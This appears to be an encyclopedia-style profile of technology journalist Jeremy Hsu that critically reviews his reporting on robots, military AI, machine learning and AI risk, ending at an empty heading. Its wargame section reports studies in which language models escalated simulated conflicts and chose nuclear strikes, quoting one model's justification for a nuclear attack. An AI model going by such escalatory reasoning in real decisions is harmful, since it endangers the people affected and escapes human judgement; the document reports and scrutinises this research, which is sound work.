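# Jeremy Hsu, science and technology journalist

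## Training and first staff jobs, to 2014

Jeremy Hsu is a science and technology journalist in New York who has written about robots, military technology, computing and artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2007. He mostly writes news stories about what researchers, companies and armed forces are doing. He includes the views of other specialists and writes for people who don't follow the field.

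Hsu earned his first degree at the University of Pennsylvania and then a master's in journalism at New York University. According to his SPACE.com profile, he joined that site and its sister site Live Science in 2010 as a senior writer. The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, also lists senior writer posts at TechNewsDaily and InnovationNewsDaily, and a later job as editor-in-chief of Indicate Media. In September 2014 he started Lovesick Cyborg, a blog for Discover magazine, and he freelanced for the next several years. He probably held the Indicate Media job during those years, because the SPACE.com profile that mentions it also mentions his work for Backchannel, an online magazine that began in 2014.

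### Penn and NYU

Hsu studied the history and sociology of science at Penn. In the opening post of the blog, *Welcome to Lovesick Cyborg* (2014), he described the field as a way of looking at science through "its people, institutions and broader society". A biologist looking at a new vaccine wants to know whether it works. A historian or sociologist of science, without necessarily doubting the results, also wants to know who paid for it, why that disease was chosen over others, whom the doctors tested it on, and how other scientists came to believe the result. Historians work mostly from archives, while sociologists are more likely to observe a laboratory, journal or funding agency at work.

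Hsu told readers of the blog that part of his plan for it came from his undergraduate studies.

At NYU, Hsu went through the Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program (SHERP). John Rennie's page *NYU SHERP* describes it as an intensive 16-month course built on hands-on practice in news, features, video and data journalism, leading to a master's degree and a certificate. Scienceline, the programme's student-run magazine, lists Hsu as a past contributor from the class SHERP 25. NYU labels the class of 2024–25 SHERP 43, so if there was one class a year, his began in 2006 and would have finished around the end of 2007. This is consistent with his statement in September 2014 that he had been a journalist for almost seven years.

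Hsu may have written for Popular Science, the American monthly, in the remaining two years or so before the staff job. In 2014 he listed it among the publications he had written for, along with Scientific American and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, but he gave no dates.

At least one robot story also seems to date from these years. In *The Future of Space Robots*, Hsu took examples from *WALL-E*, Pixar's 2008 film about a rubbish-collecting robot, and put them to a researcher named Fink, who was thinking about how probes might explore other worlds without waiting for orders. Fink wanted a robot that would scout on its own, look for anomalies, and report back when it found something interesting. It could react quickly if a geyser erupted on Saturn's moon Enceladus or a slope gave way on Mars. But he told Hsu that "curiosity in itself is not present in any of our machine systems,"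 and a real probe of the time could at best flag a reading as odd. In the film, WALL-E's childlike ways seem to distract EVE, a probe robot, from her job, but they end up helping her.

### One newsroom, several sites

Hsu's four senior writer posts in about four years almost certainly weren't job-hopping, because the sites came to have one owner. Columbia Journalism Review (2011) recounted their history. Live Science began with an editor, Robert Roy Britt, and two interns, who wrote original stories and used existing syndication deals with Yahoo and MSNBC to bring in readers. Its monthly readership grew from one million to two million within a couple of years. In November 2009 TopTenREVIEWS, a consumer reviews site that also sold the products it reviewed, moved into news by buying Live Science, SPACE.com and the comics site Newsarama from Imaginova. It renamed the whole business TechMediaNetwork.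 Over the following year Britt launched seven more sites, including TechNewsDaily.

TechMediaNetwork mentioned InnovationNewsDaily a little later in its announcement of new funding, *SPACE's Parent Company TechMediaNetwork Secures $33 Million Investment*. By then the network had more than 24 million monthly visitors and more than 90 publishing partners.

So Hsu's four titles came from one employer, and perhaps amounted to a single job. Some stories ran on more than one site. His piece about a hover vehicle reminiscent of the speeder bikes in *Star Wars*, for example, is in his article lists at both SPACE.com and Live Science. A network like that also needs writers who will cover almost anything, which may explain much of what he wrote. According to *Jeremy Hsu*, Live Science's running list of his articles, in the summer of 2010 he covered aphids that drop off plants when they feel a goat's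 warm breath, the theory that Archimedes burned Roman ships with steam cannons, and a presidential commission's look at the risks of synthetic biology.

Hsu returned often to some subjects, including soldiers and their machines, and the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot or animated face that is nearly but not quite human. Three stories in Live Science's list for 2012 deal with the uncanny valley. In one, the Japanese roboticist who first described the effect said he found the faces of the dead, and of Buddha statues, more comforting than those of living people. Hsu also regularly checked claims that sounded too good to be true. Scientists told him that $1,800 shoes supposedly made from genetically engineered stingrays were probably fake. Another story concerned a "time traveller" with a mobile phone in film footage from the 1920s, who may just have been holding an ear trumpet.

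### Plutonium, patents and kidneys

In *The 10 Most Outrageous Military Experiments*, written for Live Science, Hsu used the film *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* (2009) to introduce ten short histories of what the US government had done or tried to do to improve warfare. In April 1945, researchers injected plutonium into a car accident victim in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to see how fast the body gets rid of it. That was the first of more than 400 radiation experiments on people, and the Department of Energy didn't publish the records until 1995. By Hsu's account, the Defense Department also sprayed ships and hundreds of sailors with nerve agents such as sarin and VX, from 1963 into the early 1970s, to test its decontamination procedures.

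Other entries are more like feats of endurance. Joseph Kittinger jumped from a balloon at 102,800 feet in 1960. John Stapp rode rocket sleds 29 times and suffered concussions, cracked ribs and burst blood vessels in both eyes. In one of the odder entries, the Pentagon spent roughly $20 million between 1972 and 1996 on psychics who tried to picture distant nuclear sites.

The piece summarizes declassified history, with no outside expert to assess it. The two officials Hsu quotes, both from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, were talking about making soldiers harder to kill. He spends little time on consent, although the experiments he lists raise the question. Kittinger and Stapp knew the risks they were taking. The Seventh-day Adventists who caught Q fever in vaccine trials were drafted conscientious objectors who had volunteered for the trials. Hsu doesn't say whether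 the accident victim in Oak Ridge consented. Readers interested in the ethics of these experiments will need another source, but this story about institutions and the people they used might be a place to start for anyone wondering how Hsu's training relates to his journalism.

Live Science's *China Stakes its Claim as U.S. Rival in Innovation*, from 2010, is much more careful. It opens by reporting that China had published more than 120,000 research articles the year before, up from 20,000 in 1998, and that forecasters expected it to lead the world in patent filings by 2011. Hsu spends most of the article examining how meaningful such numbers are.

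He asked Diana Hicks, who chaired the School of Public Policy at Georgia Tech, and Mark Boroush, an analyst at the National Science Foundation. Hicks pointed out that part of the jump in articles could come from the databases, which had begun to track more Chinese journals. Quality was also a problem, as the director of one Chinese journal had reported that 31 percent of the papers submitted to it contained plagiarised material. Patent counts were hard to interpret too, because China grants a cheap, quick kind of patent for inventions with a short commercial life, without the examination that a full invention patent gets. Hsu suggests that a better measure may be the number of US patents granted to Chinese inventors, who have to meet the American standard. That number rose about fourteenfold, from 119 in 2000 to 1,655 in 2009.

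China's research budget had grown by about 19 percent a year over a decade, after inflation, while the American one grew by 3.3 percent. But the United States still spent far more in 2007, $373 billion compared with the equivalent of $102 billion in China. Hicks thought it was too early for Americans to panic, but that they shouldn't be complacent either.

### Reporting a view and holding it

The judgement that it was premature to panic is Hicks's. Hsu asked for it, found it worth printing and put it near the top of the article, but the article doesn't establish whether he agrees with it.

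News stories usually consist mostly of other people's claims, attributed to them by name, which matters for anyone trying to work out what a reporter believes. A reporter regularly covers one subject area, called a beat, and picks from it the study or event that seems worth a story. (Covering a beat is one of the two things that Fagin (2019), in *Current Topics in Science, Health and Environmental Journalism*, set out to teach at NYU, in the same programme that Hsu had attended a dozen years before.) The reporter reads the study, interviews the people who did it, and then calls specialists who had no part in it and may think it's wrong. The reporter's own judgement goes into choosing the study, the critic and the quotation that comes first.

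A commentator, by contrast, argues for a position and answers for it. Publications often mark the difference. Scientific American printed a notice above *What Are Science's Ugliest Experiments?*, a blog post by a teacher of the history of science, that the views were the author's and not necessarily the magazine's. Hsu's list of military experiments covers similar ground, and its title also contains a loaded word, "outrageous". But at most news outlets an editor writes the headline, often without asking the reporter, and the word appears nowhere in the text of Hsu's article. The closest he comes is the milder remark that some of the tests "seem outlandish in hindsight".

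Reporters do sometimes assert things in their own voice, as Hsu does in a 2013 Live Science story about 3D-printed kidneys. In 2011, the surgeon Tony Atala had held up a printed model of a kidney at a TED conference, to wild applause, and some headlines had announced that it was a real, living organ. The excitement started again in 2013, when a Chinese team printed a mass of living cells in the shape of a miniature kidney. Hsu says flatly, without attributing either claim to anyone else, that the first headlines were mistaken and the second round of coverage was overhyped.

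A bioprinter builds an object layer by layer, like any 3D printer, but uses living cells. Stuart Williams, who ran a heart research institute in Louisville, told Hsu that the Chinese team had printed the shape of a kidney but wasn't yet printing "at the level of individual cells". Williams didn't expect even the next generation of printers to work finely enough to copy a real organ. The same limit stops them from making the network of tiny blood vessels that keeps a full-sized organ alive. Kidneys are especially hard to print because they filter blood through very small structures.

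The researchers hoped that stem cells from the patient would organise themselves and fill in the detail that the printer couldn't. Keith Murphy, the chief executive of the bioprinting company Organovo, told Hsu that printing alone was unlikely to produce a full-sized kidney and that the organ would have to grow into its final form, even though he had an obvious reason to promote the technology. Researchers thought a replacement kidney was unlikely within 10 or 15 years, and planned to test drugs on the miniature versions in the meantime.

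## Freelance work on robots, military AI and machine learning, 2014 to 2022

When Hsu opened Lovesick Cyborg on 30 September 2014, he wrote that he was fascinated by "how technology shapes our human experience by triggering powerful emotions", and by how it guides people's thinking and filters what they perceive. He also wrote that he didn't obsess over the newest phones or tablets. This introduction seems to be the fullest statement of purpose he has published.

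In 2014, he planned to explore on the blog why some humanoid robots and animated characters give people the creeps, why American soldiers had risked their lives under fire to save stranded battlefield robots, and why a virtual reality headset delights one person and makes another ill. He also meant to look at friendships within online games, life with a prosthetic limb, whether drivers would trust self-driving cars, and how drones had changed war for soldiers and civilians. Another possible subject was the digital resurrection of a dead Hollywood actor.

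In the name, Hsu used "cyborg" loosely to mean anyone who uses even the simplest technology, and therefore everyone. He wanted "lovesick" to remind readers that technology affects both mind and body, and gave the example of people who can't bear to be without their phones for a day.

Discover Magazine's *Content by Jeremy Hsu* lists roughly a hundred pieces over nine pages, and the newest seem to date from June 2018. Many of the later ones fit the plan. Hsu wrote about a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, the robots of the television series *Westworld*, and why the villains of *Star Wars* avoid killer robots. He also wrote about the wrecks of Second World War ships, which fit the plan less well. By 2018 he was covering the argument among AI researchers over who they should be willing to work for, a subject the opening post doesn't mention.

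### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a centre for military AI with the defence company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre's work could include an AI-based missile, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. That report started a dispute, which Park (2018) covered for the same newspaper in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*.

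Hsu explained the technology and the dispute in a blog post that May, *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Some weapons, such as sentry guns and systems that shoot down incoming missiles, could already track a target and fire automatically. But Hsu wrote that armed forces used them for defence and typically kept a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. The researchers were worried about weapons that would search for people and kill them without human approval.

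Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president about the project. After two weeks without a reply, he proposed a boycott. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed his open letter, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. (Deep learning is the technique behind most recent AI, in which software learns patterns from many examples.) The signatories would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until the president promised that the centre wouldn't develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Conn (2018) published the letter in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against such weapons.

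They argued in the letter that autonomous weapons would make wars faster and larger, and that despots and terrorists could turn them on innocent people. Bengio gave Hsu another reason. He said machines didn't understand moral values and wouldn't in the foreseeable future, so a person had to be involved whenever someone's life or dignity was at stake. His argument would weaken if machines ever became good judges of such things, but the argument in the letter would still hold, because a weapon with excellent judgement about targets would still serve whoever owned it.

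The boycott lasted less than a week. Conn published the letter on 4 April, and by the next day KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, had denied any intention to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". The researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April, when United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were due to begin.

Hsu's headline, in which the threat "terminated" the project, is stronger than his article, which refers to the boycott's "apparent success". KAIST kept its contract with Hanwha. Russell told Hsu that a promise was the best the researchers could hope for short of KAIST giving up the contract, and that they would have to watch whether the promise meant anything. The university denied ever having had such plans, so it's hard to know whether the boycott stopped a weapon or only produced a public assurance.

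In the caption to a picture from *Terminator 2*, Hsu wrote that researchers were "less worried about a robot uprising" than about weapons that take responsibility for killing out of human hands. He cites no survey or named person for this. The caption fairly describes what the people in his article were campaigning about, but it is imprecise as a claim about the field, because Russell had also warned publicly about AI that people might be unable to control.

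Both of the people Hsu interviewed had signed the letter. Shin appears only through his statement, and nobody argues for the weapons, for example by saying that they might keep soldiers out of danger. Hsu also left out some of the campaigners' evidence. In a press release that Conn reproduced, they accused Hanwha of building cluster munitions and a sentry robot that they called fully autonomous, a description that is hard to reconcile with his remark about keeping a person in the loop.

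### Google and Project Maven

The boycotters objected to only some military uses of AI. The Engineer quoted Walsh as saying that clearing a minefield was a perfect job for a robot, and Russell told Hsu that reconnaissance, logistics and missile defence could all be ethical uses. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google was working on, was harder to classify.

Large military drones had filmed thousands of hours of video over countries such as Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan, and human analysts had to watch it. Under Project Maven, engineers trained deep learning software to find and label people and objects in the footage. In *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* (June 2018), Hsu pointed out that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built similar software to spot poachers and wildlife at night.

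More than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. They wrote that the work could "irreparably damage Google's brand" and that the military could easily use such software to help with drone strikes. On 1 June Google's managers told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. The Intercept reported that nearly a dozen employees had resigned over the contract. It also reported that Google had played the contract down as worth only $9 million while expecting the work to grow to $250 million a year. Hsu mentions Google's attempts to keep its role quiet but leaves out these figures, which makes the decision look less costly than it was.

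Hsu noted that Project Maven's goals weren't directly tied to autonomous weapons. But Russell told him that the same software can serve both purposes. A program that picks out a truck for an analyst could also pick it out for a missile with a camera. Russell thought an international ban on autonomous weapons would solve this problem, because Google's researchers could then work on defence without worrying that the military would use their AI to kill people.

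Russell's remedy, a treaty against weapons that act without people, doesn't quite answer the employees' objection, because they were worried about drone strikes, which people order. The Intercept described Project Maven's aim as helping analysts better target bombing raids on the Islamic State, so the project was already connected with killing. Hsu reported the objection and the remedy a few paragraphs apart but didn't discuss whether the remedy met the objection.

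On 7 June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. He also said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Hsu updated his post to include this and warned that the company wouldn't necessarily withhold its technology from the Pentagon in future.

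Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that by May 2026 Google had removed the weapons pledge from its website and agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Around a thousand people had signed a protest letter, but the company hadn't backed down.

### Poker, Minecraft and Alzheimer's disease

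Hsu also wrote regularly for Scientific American, which lists his stories on delivery robots, robots that sort recycling, and drones that use thermal cameras to find small land mines. His machine learning stories for the magazine from 2019 and 2020 predate ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest.

In July 2019 he reported on Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. Poker is hard for computers because players can't see each other's cards, and the right bet depends partly on what opponents think a player holds. With two players, whatever one loses the other wins, so there is a strategy that won't lose to anyone in the long run, and a program can try to get close to it. With six players that guarantee disappears, because one opponent's mistake may benefit another opponent instead.

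Hsu's *Humans Fold*, in Scientific American, explains how the poker program Pluribus worked. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon and Noam Brown of Facebook built the program, which first played a huge number of hands against itself to produce a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game. During a real hand, it improved on the blueprint by searching a few moves ahead. Searching to the end with six players would have needed far too much memory, so beyond those few moves Pluribus considered only four ways that each player might continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Considering several styles made it harder for opponents to exploit the program by changing their own.

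Pluribus then played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each time against five professionals. Facebook AI estimated that it would have won about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. It ran on two processors, whereas the Go program AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in its famous 2016 match. Hsu writes that the opponents came from a pool of 15 professionals. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), 13 took part in that test and two others each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, so he probably added the two groups together.

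Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Hsu that it was "a pretty big deal". Hsu noted that the win rate was lower than that of the best two-player programs. The suggested uses outside poker, from business negotiations to election spending, came largely from Sandholm. Hsu reports that Sandholm had start-ups that might sell the technology to companies and armed forces.

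Hsu's story *AI Takes on Popular Minecraft Game in Machine-Learning Contest* first appeared in Nature in November 2019. He began by writing that a seven-year-old can learn to find a diamond in the game from a ten-minute video, but that AI was "nowhere close" to doing so.

The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions more or less at random and repeats the ones that earn a reward. But a Minecraft player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and build a furnace before getting a diamond, and a program acting at random might only chop down a tree or two. The organisers of the MineRL contest wanted entrants to try imitation learning, which first trains the program on recordings of what people do. They recruited players and recorded about 1,000 hours of play. Each team could train its program for no more than four days and eight million steps, on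 one graphics card and six processor cores. Hsu explained that the organisers limited the hardware because the best-known successes of reinforcement learning had taken hundreds or thousands of computers, which only governments and very rich companies could afford.

More than 900 teams signed up, 39 submitted a program and ten reached the final. A few of their programs found iron ore and built a furnace, but William Guss, who led the organisers, didn't expect any of them to get a diamond. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the main weakness of imitation. A program that strays a little from what the human players did ends up in a situation it has no examples of, makes a worse mistake there, and strays further. The contest returned in 2020, and Microsoft said that DeepMind and OpenAI had joined the organisers. AI programs have found diamonds since then, so Hsu's opening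 comparison is out of date.

The October 2020 story, *AI Assesses Alzheimer's Risk by Analyzing Word Usage*, is about an IBM study that Pfizer funded. Years earlier, participants in a long-running American health study had written descriptions of a picture of a woman washing dishes while two children raid the cookie jar behind her. IBM's researchers trained software on typed copies of these descriptions. The software used misspellings, repeated words and a preference for simple phrases over complex sentences to predict, with about 70 percent accuracy, who would develop dementia associated with Alzheimer's disease before the age of 85.

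Hsu asked Jekaterina Novikova, who worked on similar technology at another company, about the 70 percent result, and she pointed out that it was based on 40 people who developed dementia and 40 who didn't. (BioSpace's *IBM and Pfizer Believe Machine Learning Can Predict Alzheimer's Risk* gives a total of 270 participants, so the researchers probably set these 80 aside for testing.) The software classified about 56 of the 80 correctly, compared with about 40 for a coin toss. With so few people, its true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

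The software would also give many false alarms in ordinary use, a problem Hsu doesn't raise. If one person in ten develops the disease by 85, and the software is right 70 percent of the time both for people who will develop it and for people who won't, about four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

Hsu made clear that the software "predicted" events already in the past, and that most of the participants were white and not Hispanic. Rhoda Au, whose team had supplied the transcripts, thought the original handwriting might have improved the results, since it can show tremors. Others were already turning to speech, which doesn't require the ability to write. In 2024, a Boston University team reached 78.5 percent using speech, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Model Predicts Alzheimer's Using Speech Analysis*. But its subjects already had mild cognitive impairment, so the two figures aren't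 really comparable.

### IEEE Spectrum and other outlets

Hsu had a more formal tie to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In January 2022 IEEE Spectrum listed him on its masthead as one of 13 contributing editors. Magazines usually give that title to regular freelancers rather than staff. IEEE Spectrum also listed him in the printed February issue, but had dropped his name by the May issue.

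Hsu wrote for Wired and for Undark, an online magazine about science and society. According to his contributor page at Hakai, a magazine about coasts and oceans, he had recently focused on deep learning and the effects of automation on society, but was still interested in conservation, space technology and military history. The Org reports that he took a staff job again in June 2022, as a technology reporter at New Scientist.

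## Reporting on AI at New Scientist from 2022

Hsu had been at New Scientist for a few months when ChatGPT appeared, and chatbots soon became a large part of technology news. The CheeLinks web index entry *AI chatbots choose nuclear strikes in wargames* credits him with a story that the magazine published on 2 February 2024. He may also have written two New Scientist stories from these years, one about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity and one about chatbots making things up, but his byline on those is unconfirmed.

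### Chatbots with nuclear weapons

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players, human or AI, choose the actions of states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind Hsu's story, in which every player was a large language model, the kind of AI system that chatbots are built on, trained on text to predict and produce language. Bloomberg had reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was testing five such models for military planning. An Air Force colonel involved in the tests thought the military could deploy one "in the very near term". The researchers Hsu interviewed in 2018 had worried about weapons that kill without a human decision. Rivera and colleagues also worried that people who still make the decision would get used to following the software's advice.

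Each game had eight nations, with colours for names and histories loosely based on those of real countries. Orange wanted its historic borders back, by force if necessary, and Red didn't accept that Pink was independent. One model played all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, it wrote private reasoning for each nation, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and sent any number of messages. A separate model then summarised the day's consequences. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention that this was a simulation.

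The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and a neutral one with no incident. They scored each action by how far it raised the level of conflict: −2 points for de-escalation, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They added up each nation's points for the day, then averaged the totals over the eight nations.

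These are the results for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions (share of all actions) | Nuclear strikes per game | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

No model significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days in any scenario, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. In some games the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers couldn't find a pattern that would have let them predict these jumps.

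The average scores are a bit misleading. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table, although it used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 never did. The score adds up actions, and Llama-2-Chat took only about a third as many as GPT-4. Five non-violent escalations also count as much as one nuclear strike. The first two columns are probably a better guide to what most readers want to know.

Nearly all the nuclear strikes came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It also produced the study's most memorable line, a justification for a nuclear attack that ended "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues reported this model's results separately because it isn't representative of the models that companies deploy. BroBible's *AI Chatbots Far Too Often Go For The Nuclear Option*, which credits New Scientist, misses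 this distinction. It attributes the line to "the AI chatbots" and wrongly describes the games as US military simulations. The chatbots GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did also choose nuclear strikes, but only in about one action in 500.

Anka Reuel, one of the researchers, told New Scientist that such studies mattered more than ever because OpenAI had recently stopped prohibiting military uses of its models. BroBible also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who responded by citing the company's usage policy. As in most of Hsu's news stories, the opinions are those of the people he reported on.

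Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They had given the nations conflicting goals, which made trouble likely even in the neutral scenario, and had tried only a limited range of instructions. They suspected that the models had learned to escalate from the academic literature on international relations, which covers how wars start more than how countries avoid them, but they didn't test this. They also had no human players in the same game for comparison.

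Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did make that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a different game. They put 214 people with backgrounds in national security, government, the armed forces or academia into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, first on the rules for using a new AI weapon and then on how to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, simulating whole teams of advisers.

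The models' choices broadly matched people's. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 10 of them and GPT-4o 9 of them, so the more capable models were less like the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically more often than people did, but all three models more often chose to hold fire unless fired on. The simulated discussions were oddly polite, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A model that can't simulate a pacifist is little use for predicting what a particular group of people would do. The game had no nuclear option, so it doesn't show whether people would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

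All these models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear superpowers through a crisis. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

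King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), described the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. That figure counts games in which both sides did at least some nuclear signalling, which can be as little as alerts and posturing. But Claude also used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a lower level.

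In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won three quarters of those with a deadline, and it used battlefield nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so it's hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

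In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne called the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautioned that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing a first strike or annihilation, and that the results don't carry over to the real world. Every game also had a winner and a loser, which may matter because a player that cares only about winning has little reason to make concessions.

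A less dramatic test produced far fewer nuclear strikes. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to choose from a short list of responses. The researchers work at a Washington think tank and at Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues listed among the companies building military decision systems on language models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, but nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

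The two studies count different things, which explains part of the gap. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so in a little over a quarter of its games. That's still well below the rates Payne found, so the pressure of a losing position, or of an opponent who has already escalated, probably accounts for much of the rest.

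Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so someone who asked only once could easily have got a different answer by asking again.

### A 5 percent chance of extinction

In January 2024 New Scientist was one of many outlets to report that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. The number came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15 percent). They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views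 about risk.

Each participant saw only some of the questions, and 1,321 people answered the one that made headlines, about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, although most headlines mentioned only extinction.

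The 5 percent is a median estimate, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, although only one of them gave that answer, and the mean is about 17 percent. If the most worried researcher says 99 instead of 60, the mean rises to 25 percent and the median doesn't change.

Measuring a probability requires counting. If 50 out of 1,000 light bulbs fail within a year, the failure rate is 5 percent, and anyone who doubts it can test another thousand. Nobody can measure the probability of human extinction this way. The survey measured what researchers believe, and they disagreed widely, with a mean answer to the same question of 16.2 percent. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5 percent an average, which most readers would take to be the mean. The Independent's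 *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In fact, 48 percent of the participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones put the chance at 5 percent or more, as did 57.8 percent of all participants.

Another 661 people answered a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction that way can't be more likely than extinction from all AI causes together. Different people answered the two versions, but the wording still seems to have affected the answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledged the problem and cited a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers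 asked.

Other researchers objected to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In some, he said, participants had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. That is true of a more general question about whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity, but not of the question behind the headlines. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would kill everyone. He thought such speculation distracted from more urgent problems.

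Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has worked hard to warn about AI. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also thought it was worth having at least one survey of whether most researchers take the risk seriously.

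Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had done. She was at least partly right. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded, and found that researchers with 1,000 or more citations were about 30 percent less likely than average to reply. This probably didn't change the result much, because they found little sign that such differences affected people's answers. Mitchell also complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That is harder to dismiss, since people who work on present-day harms might well have answered differently.

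OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, reproduced comments in which Grace called the general belief in a real risk "much more telling than the exact percentage". This seems right, and it summarizes the survey better than the headlines did. The site also reproduced comments from the philosopher Émile Torres, who noted that surveys of AI experts have a poor record of predicting the field.

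Researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next survey, about a year later, the date was 2047. The median answer to the extinction question was 5 percent in both surveys, though that consistency doesn't show the estimate is accurate.

Later estimates of the risk vary widely. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the question, and the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were not typical. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected the views of well-known figures. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the risk at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers any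 number a wild guess and the danger much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the boycott letter that Hsu covered in 2018, said 10 to 20 percent.

### Hallucinations

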